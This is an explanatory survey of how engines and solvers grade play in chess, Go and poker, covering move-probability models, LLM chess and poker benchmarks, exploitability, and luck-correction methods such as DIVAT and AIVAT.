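Regan and Haworth deal with this by looking at all the moves a player could have chosen. Guid and Bratko's original study used only the scores of the best move and the move played. But if one move is far better than the rest, most players will find it. If five moves are almost equally good, each might have a chance near 20%, and choosing the fifth-best costs almost nothing. Their model turns the scores of all the legal moves into a probability for each:

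yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move, on the logarithmic scale described above. The probability of the best move, p₀, is set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The *sensitivity* s and *consistency* c describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player reliably avoids clearly inferior ones.

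For players rated 2500, the fitted values were s = 0.093 and c = 0.499. In a level position with two legal moves, one 10 centipawns worse than the other, the model gives such a player a 67% chance of finding the better move and an expected loss of 3.3 centipawns. If the gap is 100 centipawns, the chance rises to 87%, but the expected loss also rises, to about 13 centipawns, even though the player's skill is the same. An evaluator can therefore compare players by their fitted s and c, or compare each player's actual loss with the loss the model predicts for those positions, instead of relying on the raw average loss.

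Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players of similar rating, with at least 5,000 positions in each group. In games from 2006 to 2009, s fell fairly steadily from 0.168 for players rated 1600 to 0.080 for players rated 2700. The best players matched the engine's first choice only 56% of the time, against 43% for those rated 1600, so agreement with the engine is a crude measure of skill. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3 searching 13 plies ahead and estimated its rating at only 2650 to 2700. The engine was no stronger than the best players it graded, but the fitted values of s still tracked the players' ratings.

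The correction is incomplete because the model uses only the sizes of the score differences. A move whose weakness is obvious at once counts the same as a trap that shows up only 12 plies later. Regan and Haworth propose adding scores from shallower searches to distinguish the two. Their model also treats each choice as independent of the one before, although real players follow plans. In later work, Regan cautions that such ratings measure similarity to the engine, and accuracy more than the difficulty a player creates for the opponent.

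### Equal moves, close calls and blind spots

Even a perfect engine would not capture that difficulty. Tablebases give all drawing moves the same grade, and Riis argues that no objective measure can rank them. But drawing moves can differ greatly in practice. Suppose 10% of the opponent's possible replies are blunders after one drawing move, and 90% are after another. By the rule that Anderson and colleagues fitted to amateurs, the opponent would blunder 0.7% of the time after the first move and 37.5% of the time after the second. Whether a grade should credit exploiting weak opponents is a more pressing question in poker (see "What does a poker solver's grade measure, and what does it miss?").

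Engines are also unreliable at separating moves that are nearly equal. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that comment on chess moves can recognize bad ones, using an engine's labels as the answer key. They included only clearly good and clearly bad moves because the engine's labels are unreliable in between. Of these 265 moves, 224 were sound, so a model that called every move sound would have been right 84.5% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the models on how well they detected the bad moves.

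A more serious failure is a systematic blind spot, where an engine misjudges a whole class of positions with high confidence. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, because KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until too late. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

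Retraining did not fully solve the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. An evaluator grading such games with KataGo would probably have marked the attacker's winning moves as errors until shortly before the capture. KataGo far outplays the people who use it to check their games, but its strength does not make its grades reliable in positions it misjudges.

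### How language models score

In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to grade language models' moves against an opponent that chose random legal moves, and found wide differences among the models. They defined a blunder as a move that lowered the model's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low reasoning setting and 4.2% at medium.

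The blunder rates from these games may make the models look better than they are. A random opponent soon gives away pieces, and once a model is 900 centipawns ahead, losing a pawn lowers its winning chance by only 1.5 percentage points. When Kolasani and colleagues used a real chess engine as the opponent instead, the best model they rated, o3 at low reasoning, reached an Elo rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average user was at about 611.

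Many games ended for reasons that move grades don't measure. Among models without extended reasoning, 71.9% of games ended because the model failed to give a valid instruction or took too many turns to choose a move. Models also normally had to ask for the board and the list of legal moves. When the prompt included both, o4-mini's score at low reasoning against the random opponent rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting draws as half a win.

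In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. The paper also measures how often a model picks one of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves. This measure can hide serious errors, because when only one move avoids defeat, the other two in the top three are losing moves.

By October 2026, general-purpose models had become much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against engines of known strength and rated the results on the Lichess scale, which is not directly comparable with the Chess.com figures above. They also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and asked for the best move and the line of play that would follow. They used Stockfish to check the answers for moves that lowered the winning chance by at least 10 points.

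| Model | Rating from games | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% |

Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN has a rating close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. It connects a small language model to a neural chess network, so its strength does not come from language training alone. Removing the chess network from an early version lowered its rating from 1782 to 514.

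In the table, the first-move grades separate QUEEN from Gemini more clearly than the game ratings do. With 32 games, each of the top three ratings has a standard error of roughly 80 to 90 points, by the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use. QUEEN's rating lead over Gemini is therefore about four standard errors, while Gemini's 130-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol is only about one. On the first-move grades, QUEEN leads Gemini by about seven standard errors. More games would reduce the rating errors, but a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often costs more than $15.

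A high score on selected positions does not guarantee good play over a whole game. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models in two ways, both using Stockfish's scores as the reward. Models trained on a fixed collection of positions solved more puzzles, while models trained on positions from games against an engine had a lower average centipawn loss in full games. The two kinds of training prepared the models for different positions.

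## What does a poker solver's grade measure, and what does it miss?

A poker solver's grade measures how much a decision loses against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. It misses frequency errors, which are reasonable actions taken too often or too rarely. These errors lose nothing against the equilibrium opponent, but an opponent who notices them can profit.

How often a player takes each action matters in poker because actions reveal information about hidden cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents will soon stop calling. Equilibrium play therefore usually needs a *mixed strategy*, which assigns probabilities to several actions in the same situation instead of always choosing one.

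### A bluffing game small enough to solve by hand

Two players have reached the *river*, the last round of betting, with 1 chip in the pot. The bettor holds a sure winner or a worthless hand, each half the time, and knows which. The caller's hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 1 chip or *check*, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can *fold* and give up the pot, or *call* by matching the bet. Earnings count from this point on, so neither player owns the chip already in the pot.

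The bettor should always bet a winner and should bluff, meaning bet a worthless hand, with half of the worthless hands. One bet in three is then a bluff. A call wins 2 chips from a bluff and loses 1 chip to a winner, so calling and folding are equally good at that rate. A bluff wins 1 chip if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, so bluffing breaks even when the caller calls half the time.

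At these frequencies, neither player gains by changing alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A winning hand earns ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 chips and a worthless hand earns 0, so the bettor averages 0.75. The caller gets the remaining 0.25.

| Share of worthless hands the bettor bluffs | Earnings against the equilibrium caller | Earnings against a perfect response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
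| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The perfect response is to call every bet from someone who bluffs too much and fold to every bet from someone who bluffs too little. The equilibrium caller does neither, so all five bettors earn the same against this caller.

### How a solver finds the frequencies

Most poker solvers use *counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR. *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis (Li, 2026), describes the method. The program starts with arbitrary strategies and plays both sides over many rounds. It works through every *information set*, which is everything a player can see when choosing an action (their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far). At each one, it calculates the value of every action, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play lead there.

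The *regret* for an action is its value minus the value of the current strategy. The program adds up these regrets over T rounds:

R(I, a) = Σₜ [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 1 for calling and 3 for folding, it calls 25% of the time.

In the river game, if the caller calls too often, bluffing becomes unprofitable, so the bettor's program bluffs less. Calling then loses chips, so the caller's program folds more, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The strategies keep swinging from round to round, but their averages approach one half for each player. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies approach an equilibrium as the average regret approaches zero, so the solver reports the averages rather than the final round's strategies.

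### Value errors and frequency errors

Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, poker becomes a one-player problem, like blackjack against a dealer, and decision losses are calculated as before. In the river game, checking a winner is worth 1 chip and betting it is worth 1.5, so checking has a decision loss of 0.5. With a worthless hand, bluffing and checking are both worth 0, so neither has a decision loss. These values are averages over the cards the opponent might hold (the section "Can agent tasks be built so that the best choice is computable?" covers references that use hidden cards).

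*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) divides poker mistakes into two kinds. A *value error* is choosing an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A *frequency error* is choosing one of the equilibrium strategy's actions too often or too rarely. Rock-paper-scissors has only frequency errors, because every choice earns zero on average against someone who picks at random.

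A grade of a single action can't detect a frequency error, because a bluff with a worthless hand looks the same whether the player bluffs with that hand half the time or every time. Averaging the grades doesn't reveal the error either. A player who always bluffs has an average decision loss of zero, even though a perfect response costs them 0.25 chips per hand.

Detecting such an error requires repeated choices in the same kind of situation. A bettor who bluffs with 60% of worthless hands instead of 50% differs from equilibrium by two standard errors after about (2 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 100 worthless hands. Exact situations rarely recur in full poker, so an evaluator of human players has to pool similar ones, but an evaluator of a language model can ask the same question many times.

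*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, the first player picks each option half the time, however large the prize for matching on one of them. When that prize was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned before answering picked the option with the larger prize 95% to 99.7% of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had picked it 96% of the time. Foster read 28 replies from two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium but still argued for a single option.

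Even when Foster told the models what probabilities to use, none could follow them reliably without help. A random number generator cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game itself, some models often did not use the generator. An opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, while the gains against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were indistinguishable from zero. Foster estimated these gains by choosing the opponent's best reply using half of each model's answers and measuring its earnings on the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would have overstated the gains, because the reply would have been fitted to chance patterns in those answers.

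An agent can also match the equilibrium frequencies overall and still play predictably. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 picked the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each exactly 50% of the time, as equilibrium requires. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

A poker player who never randomizes can still be unexploitable. If half of the worthless hands in the river game contain a heart, the bettor can bluff with exactly those hands. The caller cannot see the heart and so faces the right share of bluffs. Players in matching pennies have no private cards, so they have to randomize. In poker, an evaluator has to count frequencies over all the hands that look the same to the opponent.

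A frequency error may come from a language model's settings as well as from the model itself. Kingston and colleagues tested three fairly small models in five games, with the models always giving their most likely reply. They examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium policy varied its action, and in 10 of these the language model's action never changed with the situation. Adding a little randomness to the replies made such fixed behavior much rarer.

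### What it takes to measure exploitability

Exploitability combines both kinds of error in one number. As a formula, it is

exploitability = (the most any opponent can earn against the policy) − (what that opponent earns at equilibrium)

The caller can earn 0.5 chips against a bettor who always bluffs, compared with 0.25 at equilibrium, so the bettor's exploitability is the difference, 0.25. For a bettor who always bets winning hands and bluffs with a fraction b of worthless hands, exploitability is |b − ½| / 2.

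*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses this definition. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. When the constant bluffer plays the equilibrium caller, only the caller can gain by switching, so the average is 0.125. Published figures are comparable only if they were calculated with the same definition.

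To compute exploitability exactly, an evaluator needs the policy's probabilities at every information set, including rare ones, and a program that can find the best response to the whole policy. This is practical in small games, and *StratFormer* (2026) does it for one with 936 information sets. A language model does not provide a table of its probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them by sampling. Sampling 100 answers at each of those 936 information sets would take 93,600 queries. Softmax, which runs a competition for poker-playing AI policies, measures exploitability on two small games and uses full hold'em only for matches.

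Full hold'em is far too large for this, since even the two-player no-limit game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026, *PokerSkill*). One alternative is to train an opponent against the fixed policy and measure how much that opponent wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, this way. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are only lower bounds on how much Solly can lose, because a better opponent might win more, just as new attackers beat Go programs that had been retrained.

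### Language models against GTO Wizard

Provost and colleagues tested language models in two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, an agent from the poker training software company GTO Wizard. "GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", the usual poker term for equilibrium play. The agent had beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. A *big blind* is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and strong professionals win about 5 per hundred hands. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds, and adjusted the results for luck with a method called AIVAT (see "How do value estimates take luck out of a match result?").

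In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3 ranked first among the models, at −16 ± 3 big blinds per hundred hands, and GPT-4 was far behind at −136. Two months later, Li and colleagues published results for newer models against the same opponent, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Dividing their figures by 10 converts them to big blinds per hundred hands. The GPT-5 models in the table used their Extra High reasoning setting.

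| Agent | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 | 2.1 |
| PokerSkill rules without a language model | −13.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

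Provost and colleagues' summary gives standard errors for the GPT-5 models but 95% margins of error, which are about twice as wide, for the others. If we use standard errors for every model, GPT-5.3 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one standard error of the difference and Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost four. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as an agent that folds whenever it can.

If GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium, then by the performance difference lemma, a result of −16 means that GPT-5.3 loses about 0.16 big blinds per hand through value errors. Some of these errors start with misread cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of its hands.

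Frequency errors, meaning errors in how often a model takes each action, barely affect these scores because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues state that "this benchmark only evaluates EV [expected value] mistakes", and they suspect that the models are highly exploitable. For example, GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could fold to those reraises. But the prompt told the models to maximize their winnings against an approximate equilibrium player, so they had no reason to balance their play. The match results show only that a perfect opponent would win at least as much as GTO Wizard AI did.

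PokerSkill gives a language model expert-written advice for its current situation and limits it to a short list of sensible actions. It improved GPT-5.5's result by 7.5 big blinds per hundred hands, a little over two standard errors. A program that used the same rules without a language model, always taking the first action on the list, did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Anyone who read the code could predict each of that program's choices from its cards, but the benchmark cannot penalize this predictability. All three PokerSkill agents also lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but this does not show that they would beat Slumbot.

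In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still said that no major language model had won. The scores above predate GPT-6 Luna and other recent models, so they may understate how well current models play.

### Grading one action at a time

*POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) grades single decisions instead of matches. Its test has 11,000 situations from six-player hold'em, and a model scores a point for choosing the solver's preferred action. GPT-4 chose it 65.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 80.6% after training on 110,000 solved situations. The researchers balanced the test so that folding was correct no more often than the other actions, because otherwise a model that always folded would have scored close to 90%.

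PokerBench kept only situations where the solver chose one action more than half the time, but this rule does not remove mixed strategies. If the bet in the river game is half a chip, the equilibrium caller calls two-thirds of the time. PokerBench would mark every call right and every fold wrong, although calling and folding are worth the same against the equilibrium bettor. A caller who always calls would get a perfect score, but a bettor who noticed could stop bluffing and earn 0.75 chips instead of 0.67.

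In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie also argues that what matters is the mix of actions. In weyxie's tests on small river games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came close to equilibrium when they could reason first, and also found good replies to flawed strategies. The post gives no figures, but the result suggests that stronger models can choose frequencies better than most of the models Foster tested.

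*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPoker, which trains a language model to consult poker solvers. Grading such a system against the solver it consults would mostly test whether it copies the answer. The paper also reports results for eight unaided models that played 100 games against each of several poker programs. In Leduc, a six-card game, all eight lost to a CFR-based program, by totals of 8 to 114 chips. GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two programs trained by reinforcement learning. These are total chips in a much smaller game, so they cannot be compared with the GTO Wizard scores, and 100 games is a small sample.

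### When a marked loss wins more

Folding a fairly strong hand can be a clear mistake against an opponent who bets according to the equilibrium strategy but right against one who never bluffs. A solver that assumes equilibrium play will mark the fold as a loss in both cases.

PokerBench played three versions of its trained Llama model against each other, and those with higher test scores won more over 50,000 hands. But GPT-4 beat the best version by 22.2 big blinds per hundred hands, despite scoring lower on the test. This may mean the test misses some of what wins matches. Luck could also explain the margin, since the match lasted only 1,000 hands. Assuming a modest standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error is about 32 big blinds per hundred hands, which is larger than the margin.

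In 15 of 60 opportunities, GPT-4 bet into the player who had raised before the shared cards appeared. Zhuang and colleagues describe this move as losing in the long run, but GPT-4 won all 15 hands. The Llama model had trained on solutions that assume equilibrium play from both sides, where the move is rare.

Equilibrium play also gives up some profit against weak opponents. If the caller in the river game always folds, a bettor who always bluffs earns 1 chip per hand, while the equilibrium bettor still earns 0.75. Li's thesis reports that, in full poker, a version of its agent won far more from clearly flawed opponents than Slumbot did, although the agent could not beat Slumbot. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained an agent that made large gains against flawed opponents in two small poker games and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies.

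In two-player games like this one, equilibrium play guarantees at least the game's value on average, but playing to exploit an opponent does not. If the caller who seemed to fold every time starts calling every time, the player who always bluffs earns 0.5 instead of 1. An evaluator who doesn't know whom the agent will face therefore has good reason to grade against equilibrium. But the guarantee applies to a whole policy, so perfect grades on single actions don't prove that a player has it.

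When the evaluator knows something about the opponent, they can use a reference between the two extremes. A *restricted Nash response* assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays freely. The lower that probability, the closer the response stays to equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a simpler option in commercial software, a feature that lets users enter an opponent's mistakes and find out how to exploit them.

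### Situations that equilibrium never reaches

An equilibrium strategy may respond badly to moves that a player should never make. Suppose a player has a middling hand, and the opponent is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a worthless hand. The player can check and win the 1-chip pot half the time, or bet 10 chips. If the opponent calls with every winner and folds every worthless hand, the bet loses 4.5 chips on average, so the player should check.

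But equilibrium requires only that betting be no better than checking. If the opponent folded nine out of ten winning hands, a bet would still earn just 0.45 chips, against 0.5 for checking. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include folding most winning hands to a bet, because no one makes that bet in equilibrium. If someone does bet, the floor still holds, since the opponent earns 0.55 chips instead of 0.5, but calling with every winner would earn 5.5.

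A grader that only checks whether an action matches the equilibrium policy would approve most of those folds. Calculating action values solves the problem for a hand that is sure to win, because calling gains 11 chips no matter what the bettor holds. But the value of calling with a medium-strength hand depends on which hands the bettor would bet, and the equilibrium doesn't determine this because the bettor never makes that bet in equilibrium.

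Kingston and colleagues handle situations that equilibrium play never reaches by mixing a small chance of every action into the equilibrium policy, so that every situation can occur. This makes the values computable, but it assumes that players make mistakes equally often with every hand, which real opponents may not do. In two of the five games, the solver had learned nothing about these situations and gave every action the same probability, so the researchers withheld those results.

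### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. Suppose three people each choose left or right, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 chip. "Everyone left" and "everyone right" are both equilibria. If two players choose left and the third chooses right, the third loses 2 chips, even though all three chose an equilibrium strategy. Flipping a coin doesn't guarantee breaking even either, because it loses an average of 1 chip when the other two both choose left. This problem doesn't arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because each equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its player's equilibrium share on average, whatever the opponent does.

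Exploitability is also less informative here. The averaged version is zero when everyone chooses right, because nobody gains by changing alone, but a player who chooses right can still lose 2 chips. In its three-player tests, *Beyond Reasoning* trained one opponent against two fixed copies of Solly. This measures what one player could gain, but two players who adapted together might gain more.

Results at a full table also depend on who else is playing. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark, language models play one another at ten-seat tables, and models with very different styles placed well. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, has models write poker programs that compete in six-player games, and Claude 4 Sonnet came first. Neither ranking measures distance from an equilibrium, and a different set of opponents could change the order.

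### Solving a simpler game

No-limit poker allows almost any bet size, but most solvers include only a few, which can leave out the best play. If the bettor in the river game can bet 2 chips instead of 1, the equilibrium caller calls only a third of the time, and the bettor's average rises from 0.75 to 0.83, or to 0.95 with a bet of 10 chips. A solver that allows only the 1-chip bet doesn't calculate a value for these larger bets, and a grader that treats them as the nearest available size would give no credit for their advantage.

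Provost and colleagues say that Slumbot's limited set of bets makes it exploitable. GTO Wizard AI avoids a fixed set by using a neural network to help compute its strategy during play. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero, but nobody can calculate it exactly for the full game. Its large win over Slumbot is evidence that it plays well, but doesn't put an upper limit on how much a better opponent could win against it. In this respect, it is more like a chess engine than a tablebase, which gives exact results.

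## How do value estimates take luck out of a match result?

Besides grading moves, an evaluator can use a solver's values to correct the final score. The correction subtracts an estimate of how lucky each random event was, so the evaluator needs far fewer games to tell who is better. The values can be rough, because errors in them only make the corrected score noisier, as long as the evaluator chose the value function before seeing the match. Move grades are less forgiving, since a wrong reference policy makes them wrong.

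### Correcting a single game

Suppose a player stakes 1 on a game that starts with a draw equally likely to be good or bad. The player's chance of winning is 80% after a good draw and 20% after a bad one. The player gains or loses 1, so the average result is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1.

A good draw is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bad one −0.6. The evaluator subtracts this luck from the result, so after a good draw a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. The average is still 0, but the variance falls to 0.64.

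An evaluator who knows only that good draws are better might value them at 1 and bad ones at 0. The average of these values is 0.5, so the luck is +0.5 or −0.5, and the correction works almost as well:

| Value of a good draw | Value of a bad draw | Average corrected result | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.08 |

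The last row has the values backward, which doubles the noise but doesn't change the average. The evaluator takes the value of what happened, minus the average value of everything that could have happened, weighted by the true probabilities, and subtracts this difference from the match result. The difference averages zero whatever the values are. An estimate that is right on average is called *unbiased*.

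Statisticians call the quantity being subtracted a *control variate*. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general form:

corrected result = v − c(w − ω)

Here v is the result, w is the control variate, ω is the known average of w, and c is a constant. The best choice of c reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between v and w. The correlation between the draw and the result is 0.6, which gives the 36% reduction above.

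The luck terms in blackjack are corrections of this kind, made with exact values. After we subtract them, standing on 16 against a 7 counts as −0.4754 whether or not the dealer busts. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) describes an earlier blackjack method by David Wolfe that needs no values for single situations. It takes the player's winnings on a hand, subtracts what a baseline policy would have won on the same hand, and adds back the baseline's known average. This cut the standard deviation by a factor of up to 50, but it tends to score nearly optimal decisions too low when they turn out badly.

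### From DIVAT to AIVAT

In poker, the evaluator usually doesn't know the opponent's strategy, and results are very noisy. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

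The organizers had already tried to reduce luck by dealing duplicate hands, with paired professionals in separate rooms playing opposite sides of the same deal. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) calls the improvement modest. If a player folds in one room while play continues in the other, the rest of the deal can't be compared.

In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan first tried comparing each decision with the best one for a player who could see all the cards. This comparison penalized players for betting strong hands that happened to be second best. It also favored cautious players, because they reached the last round with such hands less often.

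Their replacement, *DIVAT*, compares the betting with a simple baseline strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The baseline bets according to the strength of a player's own hand and never bluffs. DIVAT then uses both players' cards to calculate the value of any departure from the baseline. In one example, Alfred has a 76.4% chance of winning after the first three shared cards. He and his opponent, Betty, each put in 2 small bets during that round, 1 more than they would have under the baseline. After subtracting the extra bet Alfred put in, the 2 extra small bets in the pot are worth 0.764 × 2 − 1 = 0.53 small bets to him.

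The last card gave Betty the best possible hand, and Alfred lost 11 small bets in all. But the baseline would have played the last round as he did, so DIVAT did not penalize him for that round. It rated him 1.46 small bets ahead for the whole hand, or 1.19 in a more accurate version that accounts for future betting.

Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a match between a program that always calls and one that always raises. Neither has an advantage, but after 100,000 hands one was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand. DIVAT estimated the difference at 0.0009 and cut the variance by a factor of 5.5.

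Alfred's 0.53 depends on cards he couldn't see, so it would be a poor grade for his decision. It is acceptable as part of an average because such advantages even out over many hands. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) supplied the theory, which separates what the evaluator knows, such as the odds of drawing a card, from what they can only guess, such as how a human will play. The estimate is unbiased even if the guess is wrong, and it is the best possible if the guess is right.

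DIVAT's baseline took expert work and applied to only one game. White and Bowling's *MIVAT* learns its value function from past hands instead, using features such as the strength of each hand multiplied by the size of the pot. It needs the probabilities of the chance events but no player's strategy. White and Bowling trained it on one set of hands and tested it on another:

| Game | Standard deviation of winnings | After MIVAT |
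|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit, program against humans | 5.67 | 2.39 |
| Two-player no-limit, programs only | 42.3 | 32.4 |
| Six-player limit, programs only | 28.0 | 22.9 |

In the first game, MIVAT came close to DIVAT's 2.24 without the hand-built baseline. The gains in the other two games were smaller, perhaps because the features left out important facts such as the betting so far.

MIVAT doesn't correct for the players' own random choices. If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, they can treat that player's choices as chance events too. They can also average over the private cards that player might have held, a method called *imaginary observations*. *AIVAT*, by Burch and colleagues, combines all of these corrections.

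The river game from the poker section is small enough to show each step. Suppose the evaluator is testing the bettor against the equilibrium caller, and the bettor bets every winning hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones. The bettor averages 0.75 chips per hand, but the result of a single hand can range from −1 to 2.

The caller can't see the bettor's hand, so they would have responded the same way to a bet with either hand. When the bettor bets, they hold the winning hand two-thirds of the time. If the caller calls, the evaluator credits the bettor with ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1 chip, whichever hand the bettor held. If the caller folds, the bettor gets 1 chip anyway. Every bet now counts as 1 chip and every check as 0.

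The bettor bets three-quarters of the time, so the average of these values is 0.75. The correction for this choice subtracts 0.25 after a bet and adds 0.75 after a check. Every hand then counts as exactly 0.75, so one hand is enough to measure the strategy.

| Method | Corrects for | Evaluator must know | Variance in the river game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | Only the result | 0.94 |
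| MIVAT | Chance events | Their probabilities | 0.38 |
| Imaginary observations | The tested player's private cards, and choices that end the hand | That player's strategy | 0.19 |
| AIVAT | Chance events, private cards and all the tested player's choices | The probabilities and that player's strategy | 0 |

In full no-limit hold'em, the values are only estimates and the opponent's choices remain uncorrected, so some noise is left. Burch and colleagues took their values from a much simplified version of the game and tested the methods on a million hands:

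| Method | Standard deviation, in chips per hand | Hands needed to match 1,000 uncorrected hands |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.96 | 1,000 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 673 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 383 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 97 |

AIVAT therefore needs about a tenth as many hands, and more accurate values reduce that number further. In Leduc, the six-card game, AIVAT used nearly exact values and one player's strategy to cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players used the equilibrium strategy. When the opponent called or raised at random, the cut was only 75% because the same values no longer described the game well. Correcting for the random player's choices as well made the estimate slightly noisier than correcting only for the other player's, because the values assumed a very different opponent.

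Schmid reports a larger reduction in the hands needed for DeepStack, a program that computes fresh values as it plays. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22 big blinds per hundred hands before correction and 48.6 ± 4 after it. Without the correction, reaching that smaller margin of error would have taken about 30 times as many hands. DeepStack finished ahead of all 11 professionals who completed their 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

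### How Pluribus lost chips and was still judged the winner

In 2019, the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em, each against five professionals from a group of 13. According to Kim and Sandholm, Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per hundred hands before any correction for luck, with a standard error of 8.8. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reported that, after applying AIVAT, it won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

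These figures are consistent. The uncorrected result was too noisy to show whether Pluribus was winning or losing, and it is only 1.3 of its standard errors from +4.8. Getting a standard error of 2.5 without AIVAT would have required about 124,000 hands. At the professionals' pace of about 180 hands an hour, the additional hands would have taken more than 600 hours.

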